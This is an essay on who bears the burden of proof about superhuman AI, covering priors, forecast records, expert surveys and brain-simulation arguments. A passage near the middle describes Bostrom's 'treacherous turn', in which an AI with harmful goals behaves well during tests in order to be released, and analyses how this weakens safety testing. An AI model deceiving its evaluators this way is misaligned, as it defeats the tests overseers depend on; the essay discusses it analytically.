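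Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether one AI system performs as well as people on one task. They decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as unimportant. In Halsey's hypothetical example, biologists decide that a difference of less than 10 heartbeats a minute between walking and rutting deer is unimportant. They then run two tests, one to reject the hypothesis that the difference is above +10 and the other to reject the hypothesis that it is below −10. AI researchers could do the same with a margin of two percentage points on an exam. Rejecting both hypotheses would be good evidence about that system and that exam, but it would not establish a general claim about brains and computers.

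The claim that past trends continue is the easiest to make testable. A researcher can fit a curve to past measurements, use their scatter around the curve to estimate how far new ones should fall from it, and reject the null hypothesis if they fall much further. This null hypothesis is a forecast, which may include AI passing human level on the measured task by some date. But there are many trends to choose from, and the choice of measure, period and scale can change the forecast completely. For example, a rise in a score from 2% to 4% is only two percentage points on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A break in the trend would also be weak evidence about whether superhuman AI is possible, since progress can slow down for years and then resume.

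Finally, the null could be that nothing unusual happens, and the next few years will be much like the last few. This is testable if "unusual" means outside the historical range of something measurable, such as annual economic growth. Without such a definition, this null can conflict with the assumption that trends continue. If AI has been improving quickly, further fast improvement would continue the trend but may have very unusual results.

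So only the last two candidates, which are about what will happen by some date, can provide a testable distribution; the two about possibility provide none. Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, also requires that rejecting the null be informative. Nobody would learn anything from an experiment that rejected the null that an anvil and a feather are equally likely to break a glass. Trott recommends experiments in which competing theories predict different results. A sceptic whose theory implies that a certain kind of AI will fail at a certain task could contribute to such an experiment even if the two sides didn't agree on which of them is the null.

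### Popper's swans

Another argument for treating "no machine can exceed humans" as the default comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He pointed out an asymmetry between two hypotheses:

- All swans are white.
- At least one swan is not white.

No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next one might be black, but a single black swan refutes the hypothesis and proves that black swans exist. Popper concluded that scientists should test universal theories by trying to refute them. If superhuman machines are like black swans, it may seem that we should assume there are none until someone produces one.

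The asymmetry holds for the claims about AI, since one is universal and the other existential. But it only concerns which observations could settle the question, not which hypothesis is more probable now. Before the 1990s, for instance, nobody had confirmed a planet around another star. A single such planet would have refuted the claim that no other star has planets, but no list of stars without detected planets could have proved it. Astronomers still had good reason to expect other planets, because the Sun is a fairly ordinary star and their instruments could hardly have detected any. In 2017, the mathematician Häggström coined "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of using such asymmetries to put the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis one dislikes.

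White swans are some evidence that all swans are white, but Europeans could see thousands of them without learning anything about Australia, where black swans live. Similarly, the machines people have built so far are a small, unrepresentative sample of all possible machines.

Refuting a null hypothesis is also not always as simple as in the example. A reader of Trott's essay objected that anyone who finds a black bird still has to show that it's a swan. This will matter for AI because a critic can accept everything a system has done and still deny that it matches people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

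### A number instead of a null

People who want a starting point can state a prior probability openly. One method of choosing it goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He supposed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without success, the expected value of p is

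1 / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the observed record. If we count each year since 1956, when AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth College, as a failed attempt at AGI, then 70 failures give a chance of success of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and about 12% within ten years.

The problem is that the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any failures, and a 91% chance within ten years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the people at Dartmouth should have made these forecasts under the rule. The result also depends on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly ones.

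Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the rule in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to the first half of the definition of superhuman AI. His main change was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If this is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

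1 / (N + n/v),

where v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how slowly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. With N = 300, v = 1 and 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%.

The table applies the formula with v = 1 to the 70 years from 1956 to 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of 70 years without success | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
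|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

The second column shows why failure is often weak evidence. Someone who started with a first-year chance of 1/300 would have given 70 years of failure a probability of 81%, so the failure favours impossibility by a ratio of only 1.2. Under Laplace's rule, the same failure would have been very unlikely. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson described a person who initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The failures up to 2020 raise that probability above 90% if the other 80% follows Laplace's rule, but only to 29% if it follows a first-year chance of 1/100. The absence of AGI should therefore count as weaker evidence of impossibility for people who expected it to be hard than for people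 who expected it at once.

Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other achievements. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. He also considered how rarely a technology has transformed work and society, and how often famous mathematical conjectures were solved, which was about a 1 in 170 chance per year for each. He thought each comparison weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. That best guess gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate rose when he counted growth in the number of researchers and in computing power as trials, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

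Critics objected most to the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's explanation on the forum LessWrong, argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance of success. Another commenter replied that Edison found the filament for his light bulb by trying thousands of materials, with no better chance on later tries than on earlier ones. The first answered that this was true only of the last stage, because dozens of designs already worked by the late 19th century, while inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on a light bulb for centuries with no chance of success. Davidson had also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chances in these models were much lower in the early years, but after a few decades they were within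 a factor of two of those in his main model.

A more serious limitation is that Davidson's model deliberately ignores how capable AI had become and how fast it was improving, which he admitted was the most important evidence for some people. In 2020 he thought this omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but by 2026 it probably makes them too low. He also conceded that knowing AGI hadn't arrived may have influenced his choice of first-year chance, in which case he counted that evidence twice.

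The report was about when AGI will arrive. Davidson's central estimate includes an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, but he set this figure by intuition, and a sceptic who prefers 90% can use that in the same formula. The method is still better than an undefined null, because both people must state the number they disagree about and can calculate how much the record of failure should change it.

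### How the quiet default has performed

Forecasts with deadlines can directly test the assumption that nothing unusual will happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

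Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on his panel, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

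Forecasts were also wrong outside mathematics. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take people three hours, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

A default assumption that nothing unusual would happen would have been badly wrong about what AI can do but right about its effect on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

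Todd attributes his forecasting errors partly to having to choose between two trends. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last or progress would return to its earlier rate. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. "Past trends continue" would therefore have been a good default only for someone who had picked the right trend.

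These results are good evidence against assuming slow progress, though weaker than the number of failed forecasts suggests, because many of the measures rose for the same reasons and so are not independent tests. Todd was also defending his own article against accusations of hype. A forecaster who is wrong about the speed of AI progress could still be right about where it will end.

### Two readings of technological history

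In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about the future of AI largely because they interpret the history of technology differently. "Transformationalists", many of whom see technological progress as exponential, expect AGI to change society profoundly. "Skeptics" doubt this, some because they think all growth eventually levels off in an S-curve.

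The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued about this for years, partly using the same data. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he thinks new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Fisher and Severini criticize both. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of people, but it has passed 90% in the United States.

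Simple mathematics shows why the data don't settle the matter. A standard S-curve with ceiling L is

y = L / (1 + e^(−kt)),

and long before it levels off it is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(kt). When the S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it is lower than the exponential by that same fraction. At 1% of the ceiling the two differ by 1%, which is usually too little to notice in real measurements. By the time the difference is obvious, much of the growth has already happened.

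Skeptics have a better argument from economics than from curve-fitting. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study that found research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort. This could slow AI progress, but progress can continue if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and AI may do some of that research.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists bear a heavy burden of argument, because they must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history follows stable long-run patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a reasonable demand of someone who says that AGI will soon transform society. But a person who claims only that superhuman AI is possible doesn't need exponential growth, since slow progress would also get there if nothing stopped it. Progress that followed an S-curve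 would fall short only if it levelled off below what superhuman AI requires, and the early part of the curve gives almost no information about where it will level off.

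## Who has been asked to prove what

People on each side of this debate have told the other to prove its case, but they have often had different claims in mind. Some were discussing whether superintelligence can exist, and others whether people will build it by 2100, how fast it would improve, or whether it would be safe.

### The Gothenburg dispute

In May 2016 the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin gave a seminar in Gothenburg criticising two books that warned about superintelligence, one by Bostrom and one by their local colleague Häggström. *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) made a similar case. It said that most or all of the argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) seems to rest on "mere logical possibility". Dubhashi and Lappin accepted that superintelligent agents are possible in principle, but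 argued that many other threats are too, and that people need a good estimate of a risk and a good understanding of the science behind it before responding. They thought climate change and gene editing met this standard but superintelligence didn't.

They also had reasons to think that superintelligence was a long way off. Almost all recent advances in machine learning were in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and had needed large amounts of labelled training data. No system was improving itself in the loop that Good had imagined. Copying the brain looked no more promising. Researchers had mapped nearly all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006, but they had learned little from the map about how the worm's brain works. This was a fair description of AI in 2017, although developers have since trained general-purpose language models largely on unlabelled text.

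Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that the probability of superintelligence was "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". This claim needs its own support, beyond doubts about other people's arguments. Yet they admitted in the same sentence that a meaningful estimate of the probability is difficult to compute. If so, a very low estimate is as hard to justify as a high one.

Häggström replied on his blog in February 2017 with two hypotheses:

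- H1: Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not attain it by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck.
- H2: Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can attain it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Häggström thought that neither H1 nor H2 was obviously more plausible at the outset, so both sides should have to give reasons. He complained that Dubhashi and Lappin treated an achievable superintelligence like Popper's non-white swan, and took H1 to be correct until somebody built one. He called this habit vulgopopperianism. To show how arbitrary it was, he invented an opponent, O.V., with the reverse preference, which he didn't endorse either. According to O.V., if H2 is false there must be a definite obstacle, such as a proof that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until somebody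 produces that obstacle, O.V. accepts H2 and dismisses everything Dubhashi and Lappin say as showing the "mere logical possibility" of H1.

O.V.'s demand for a provable obstacle is also unfair for a reason Häggström didn't mention. H1 is only the claim that superintelligence won't arrive by a certain date, so it could be true without any such obstacle if superintelligence takes 200 years of ordinary research. It would be reasonable to ask for a provable obstacle from someone who claims that superintelligence is impossible.

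Häggström's symmetry between H1 and H2 is best understood as a rule about who has to give reasons. It can't mean giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%, because the same reasoning would then give a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2500, leaving no chance that it arrives in between. How plausible H1 and H2 are depends heavily on the date, and a later date always favours H2.

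As Häggström understood the discussion, all three accepted that intelligence arises from natural processes, and that evolution is unlikely to have come anywhere near the best possible intelligence when it produced the human brain. Some arrangements of matter would therefore be far more intelligent than people. This is a claim of physical possibility, which is much stronger than "mere logical possibility", or freedom from contradiction. The two sides disagreed about whether superintelligence would be technically possible by a certain date, so neither was asking the other to prove that it is possible in principle.

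### Charges of faith and demands for proof

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, sets a harsher burden of proof. It discusses the claim that the singularity, a predicted runaway growth of machine intelligence that leaves people far behind, will happen within about a century. The paper calls this claim "weighty-and-unseen", like many religious claims, and allows three attitudes to such claims. Rationalists believe them only if there is a proof or a compelling deductive argument, and empiricists only after perceiving the thing itself. Fideists believe them on faith, without evidence or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord find no good deductive argument for the singularity, and nobody has seen it, so they conclude that its believers are fideists and that science shouldn't take the belief seriously.

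This scheme leaves out most of the reasons people have for beliefs about the future. A farmer can't see next year's harvest or deduce it from axioms, but when she plants her crops she is relying on evidence that falls short of proof, not on faith. The scheme would also classify the belief that the singularity will not happen as faith, since nobody can perceive or prove that either.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord do offer one piece of evidence against the singularity. In 2011, when they wrote, a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. But an observation can be evidence against a claim only if its opposite would have been evidence for it. Language models now converse much better than toddlers, so by the same reasoning this is evidence for the singularity. Both pieces of evidence are probably weak, because someone who expected the singularity within a century needn't have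 expected fluent machines by 2011.

Selmer Bringsjord later agreed to write the "No" side of a debate book on whether AI will succeed. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues the "Yes" side and puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, regards AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, and would consider it a complete success if all or nearly all the essential aspects of cognition turned out to be computable. This would mean matching human thought, whereas superhuman AI must also exceed it.

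Rapaport argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a mathematical or logical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. Turing gave such a proof for another problem when he showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Mathematicians usually prove such results by assuming that a suitable program exists and deriving a contradiction. Failing to find a program does not prove that none exists, so Rapaport rejects arguments, such as Landgrebe and Smith's, that infer impossibility from the limits of known methods. Several people have offered proofs that cognition is not computable, but none has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no reason to believe AI will not succeed.

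This is too much to ask of sceptics. People reasonably doubt many things that nobody has disproved, and there could be strong evidence, short of proof, that AI is impossible. Suppose researchers had spent decades with far more computing power than the brain has and a detailed knowledge of how it works, and still couldn't reproduce some ordinary mental skill. That would be a good reason to suspect that the skill isn't computable.

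Rapaport also suggests that it may be impossible to prove that cognition is not computable, even if that is true, because cognition is an informal notion and a mathematical proof can only be about something exactly defined. If so, nobody would have found a proof whichever view is correct, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither view. The lack of a proof is more informative about aspects of cognition that researchers can define precisely, because someone could have found a proof about those.

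Rapaport's conclusion is also broader than his argument. He sets physical limits aside, and he grants that people may never solve some of the problems because they lack the ingenuity, time or money. Any of these could be a reason to believe AI will not succeed in practice.

His answer to the charge of faith is stronger. He borrows a passage by the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam on the unity of science to say that researchers can tentatively accept a hypothesis and work on it without claiming to have established it. Choosing what to work on is a practical decision that needs little justification. A researcher who wrongly assumes that cognition is computable loses some years of work, but may learn which parts of cognition are not computable.

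### The burden on an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) asks for proof of a much stronger claim than that superhuman AI is possible: that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doubts that the growth would be fast enough for long enough to reach that level. He doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence.

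He has good reason to call the growth claims strong. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. These figures follow from the equation

dI/dt = k(1 + I) × I,

where I is the AI's intelligence, which starts at 1. The bracket is the effort that goes into improving the AI, with the 1 standing for a constant effort by human researchers and the I for the AI's own contribution. The last I appears because the model assumes that improvements get easier as the AI gets smarter. The constant k is set so that people working alone would double the AI's intelligence in 18 months.

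Nearly everything depends on that last factor. The table shows what happens to the same equation under other assumptions about difficulty.

| How hard the next improvement is | Equation | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gets easier in proportion to I | dI/dt = k(1 + I) × I | 18 months |
| Stays the same | dI/dt = k(1 + I) | 13 years |
| Gets harder in proportion to I | dI/dt = k(1 + I) / I | 2,100 years |

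Bostrom supported the first assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a constant effort had produced those doublings, chips would have been getting easier to improve. But Thorstad points out that the effort grew. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because companies spent far more on it. He sees the same pattern in drug research. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.

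His other reasons concern what might hold back an explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

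These are strong objections to infinite intelligence in 18 months, but they don't rule out acceleration. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes the AI's research output eight times as large, because the AI is smarter, runs faster and runs in more copies, successive doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months. If output only doubles, they take 12, 24 and 48 months. The dispute is about whether research output would rise faster than difficulty, and drug approvals are weak evidence on that, because the research didn't improve the researchers.

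The point about linear gains depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A linear rise in Elo is thus an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so it is hard to tell whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially.

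Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and that its advocates therefore need excellent evidence. This is the first of his five reasons for scepticism. But the main reason for a low prior is that growth usually runs into the kinds of trouble he describes in the other four, so counting all five partly counts the same evidence twice. Many AI researchers evidently start from a different prior. In the *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent gave "about even" odds that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, although that isn't the same as accepting growth of many orders of magnitude.

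Defenders of the hypothesis have a more direct reply: growth of this kind has happened before. Over thousands of years the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically, meaning that its growth rate rose as it got larger. Predicting that an old pattern will resume is less extraordinary than predicting something unprecedented. But world population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the 20th century, and Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which it would become infinite by 2026 if this continued. It is now on course to level off at around 11 billion. Past growth makes another acceleration more believable, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would last long enough for an intelligence explosion.

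Thorstad's arguments do not count against the possibility of superhuman AI, since slow progress could also lead to it. He also concedes that AI may approach human intelligence, which would already be most of the way to superhuman AI.

### Whether high stakes move the burden

During the argument in Gothenburg, somebody on Facebook asked Dubhashi whether H2 might be worth considering even if improbable, since human survival could depend on it. According to Häggström, Dubhashi answered sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at the CERN particle physics laboratory and destroying the world.

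The reply was that the two cases differ because physicists had strong arguments that the collider was safe. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck very dense stars for billions of years, with at least as much energy as the collisions at CERN. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars would no longer exist. Nobody had a comparable argument for superintelligence, only a hunch that the probability was small.

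This is a good answer to Dubhashi's comparison, but the lack of a safety analysis doesn't make a disaster likely. Anyone can invent disasters that nobody has analysed, and the sceptical side fairly asked whether people must consider every scenario, however crazy. They don't have to, but they need a way to choose which ones to consider. Physicists examined black holes because some theories implied that the collider might make them. There was a similar reason to consider superintelligence, since even Häggström's opponents agreed that it was physically possible, and many people were trying to make AI more capable.

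High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, but they don't make the probability larger. Suppose there is a 5% chance of superintelligence by some date and, if it arrives, a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. A precaution that removes a tenth of this risk is worth taking if it costs less than 1/2,000 of the harm a catastrophe would cause. If the chance of superintelligence were 50%, the precaution would be worth taking if it cost less than 1/200 of that harm.

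Some authors use the stakes to put the burden of proof on sceptics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort doubts about the dangers of AI by the mistake they think each involves. One of their headings is "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They are right that ignorance is a poor reason for calm, and they compare waiting for the danger to appear with buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. But fire extinguishers are sensible because they are cheap and house fires are fairly common. They also argue that a "non-zero possibility" of early superintelligence favours preparing immediately, but there is also a non-zero possibility of a black hole at CERN. To justify a particular precaution, they would need to show that the danger is probable enough for the precaution's benefits to outweigh its downsides.

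Part of the confusion comes from treating the burden of proving safety as the burden of proving possibility. Regulators require a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, without doubting that the drug can exist. A critic of AI could likewise accept the burden of showing that superhuman AI is possible while insisting that a company that wants to build it show that it would be safe. The company might prefer the opposite arrangement, but it can't consistently tell investors that superhuman AI is coming and tell regulators that nobody has shown it to be possible.

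In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar Danaher makes a charge about standards of proof that concerns only safety. The paper compares Bostrom with sceptical theists, who defend belief in God. Critics of religion argue that some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no greater good. They infer that it probably serves none, so a perfectly good God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to make this inference, because God may have reasons that nobody can understand.

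Bostrom argues similarly against critics who suggest testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. He answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI with harmful goals would behave well during the tests in order to be released, and he calls its later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". Both arguments appeal to the limits of human understanding and the abilities of a superior mind to deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem.

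Danaher argues that if an AI could hide its abilities as well as its goals, then for all anyone knew, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be a superintelligence waiting to act. He sees two possible conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom's reasoning is absurd and rests on an "absurdly low modal standard", by which a scenario need only be barely possible to be taken seriously. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be even more worried than he is and stop all AI research.

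A calculation suggests that we don't have to accept either. Suppose a safe AI always passes a test and a dangerous one passes with probability d. Passing then multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by 1/d. If d is 10%, the odds become ten times better, but if d is 100%, passing doesn't change them. In these terms, Bostrom argues that d approaches 100% for an AI that is clever enough to recognise the test and has a motive to cheat. There was no evidence that Watson could recognise a test and cheat on it, so people could trust tests of Watson without trusting the same tests of a superintelligence.

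This also answers Danaher's comparison of Bostrom with the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume's doubt applies equally to every inference from experience, whereas Bostrom gives a reason to distrust one kind of inference, and people can investigate whether that reason applies to a given system. If it does, a developer can't meet a burden of proof about safety by pointing only to the system's good behaviour. Whether superhuman AI is possible is a separate question, since a machine could be superhuman even if no one could test it.

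### What surveys of experts can settle

Dubhashi and Lappin claimed that most researchers at the forefront of AI shared their view that superintelligence was exceedingly improbable in the foreseeable future. Surveys can test this claim, and Pigliucci and Boudry would consider it relevant because they want prior probabilities to come from agreement among experts.

Surveys of AI researchers make it hard to present dismissal of the whole subject as the expert view. Thorstad cites a survey of the most-cited AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Human-level AI is less than superintelligence, so a researcher could have accepted these figures and still agreed with Dubhashi and Lappin. But when a commenter on Häggström's blog presented dismissal of the whole subject as the expert view, Häggström answered that the surveys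 made "the computer scientists' position" a bad misnomer.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers with published results. It covers 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of AI forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI and median date for reaching it. The table compares these surveys with an open survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

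| Survey | Milestone | Even chance or median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

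None of these questions is directly about whether superhuman AI is possible. According to AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues either gave participants a probability and asked for a year, or gave them a year and asked for a probability. But anything people achieve must be possible, so somebody who gives a 50% chance of a milestone by 2047 must give at least a 50% chance that it is possible. In the earlier survey of highly cited researchers, the median respondent's 90% chance of human-level AI by 2070 leaves at most 10% for the view that it is impossible. A sceptic starting from 10% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 171 to become 95% confident of impossibility. If expert opinion is the test, the evidential burden falls on those who deny that machines can match people.

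The dates are much less useful. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the date for an even chance was 69 years later for occupations than for tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that the date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before, and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Someone who used these dates to decide who bears the burden of proof on timing could get a different answer depending on the wording of the question and the year of the survey.

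Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The gap between 2030 and 2050 in the table probably has more to do with the participants than with the small difference in definition. Journalists can find even earlier dates. In November 2026, Croxton found experts who said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026). They may be right, but a few people chosen for an article can't show what the field believes. Some forecasts also don't define what they predict. Lee points out that the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, forecasts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

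Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, because it hasn't happened yet, and success at forecasting in other fields may not carry over. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) selects most of its superforecasters from the most accurate 2% in a tournament run by a US intelligence agency, yet superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's comparison. Todd also found that readers would have done well to expect whatever company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

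Forecasts of nearer events can at least show which experts to trust more. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. AI solved one in September 2026. The first group had given this outcome 2.7 times the probability that the second group had, which is a modest reason to give more weight to the first group's other forecasts.

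Researchers have opinions on safety that don't depend on agreeing when such AI will arrive. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at everything were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. By November 2026, Sandle (2026) had reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems.

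## The argument that a brain can be computed, and so matched and surpassed

Surveys show that many experts think machines can match people, but not whether they have good reasons. The most common argument starts from the brain:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone needs.
3. So a computer can do whatever a brain does.
4. Engineers can speed up and improve the systems they build.
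5. So a computer can surpass a brain.

Even some critics accept the beginning of this argument. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk mocking worries about superintelligence, grants that the brain is an ordinary but very complicated arrangement of matter. It also grants, with an important condition, that people could copy the brain in electronics "if we knew enough, and had the technology".

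A non-physical part of the mind would block the argument only if it affected what people do and engineers couldn't reproduce it. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for a non-physical process of this kind. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

No single brain can do everything people do, so the argument extends to many brains. If a computer can simulate one brain, several computers can simulate the best person in each field. Together they would match people at virtually all intellectual tasks, although the cost might be enormous.

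### Three claims about what computers can do

People often cite "the Church–Turing thesis" to defend the claim that a computer can simulate a brain, but they may mean any of three claims by it.

- The Church–Turing thesis of 1936 is about procedures. A Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, given enough time and paper.
- Deutsch's principle of 1985 is about physics. A universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist.
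- The physical Church–Turing thesis requires only approximation. A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy one cares to specify.

The original Church-Turing thesis doesn't imply that a computer can simulate a brain. Turing defended it by analysing a clerk who recognises a limited number of symbols, looks at a limited stretch of paper at once and has a limited number of relevant states of mind. A person doing long division by written rules fits this description, but the person's brain cells aren't following such rules. The philosopher John Searle wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* answers that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support claims of this kind.

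Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, calls a simulation perfect if its outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of the real system in every possible experiment. A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a classical system, because the system has a continuum of possible states, which is more than the number of finite inputs a Turing machine can take. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it can't compute any more functions of whole numbers. Ordinary quantum effects in the brain might therefore make a simulation slow, but they wouldn't make thought uncomputable.

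The argument requires only an approximate simulation of a brain. Temperature, blood sugar and random activity in cells slightly change a brain from one moment to the next, and people can still do algebra, so simulation errors smaller than these disturbances shouldn't matter either. But the simulation has to be reasonably efficient, since one that took a billion years to finish a sentence would be useless.

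Nobody has derived a principle of efficient, approximate simulation from the laws of physics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015), partly because physicists don't yet know all the laws. They lack a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so it is unclear whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. This gap probably doesn't matter for brains, which are warm, wet and light.

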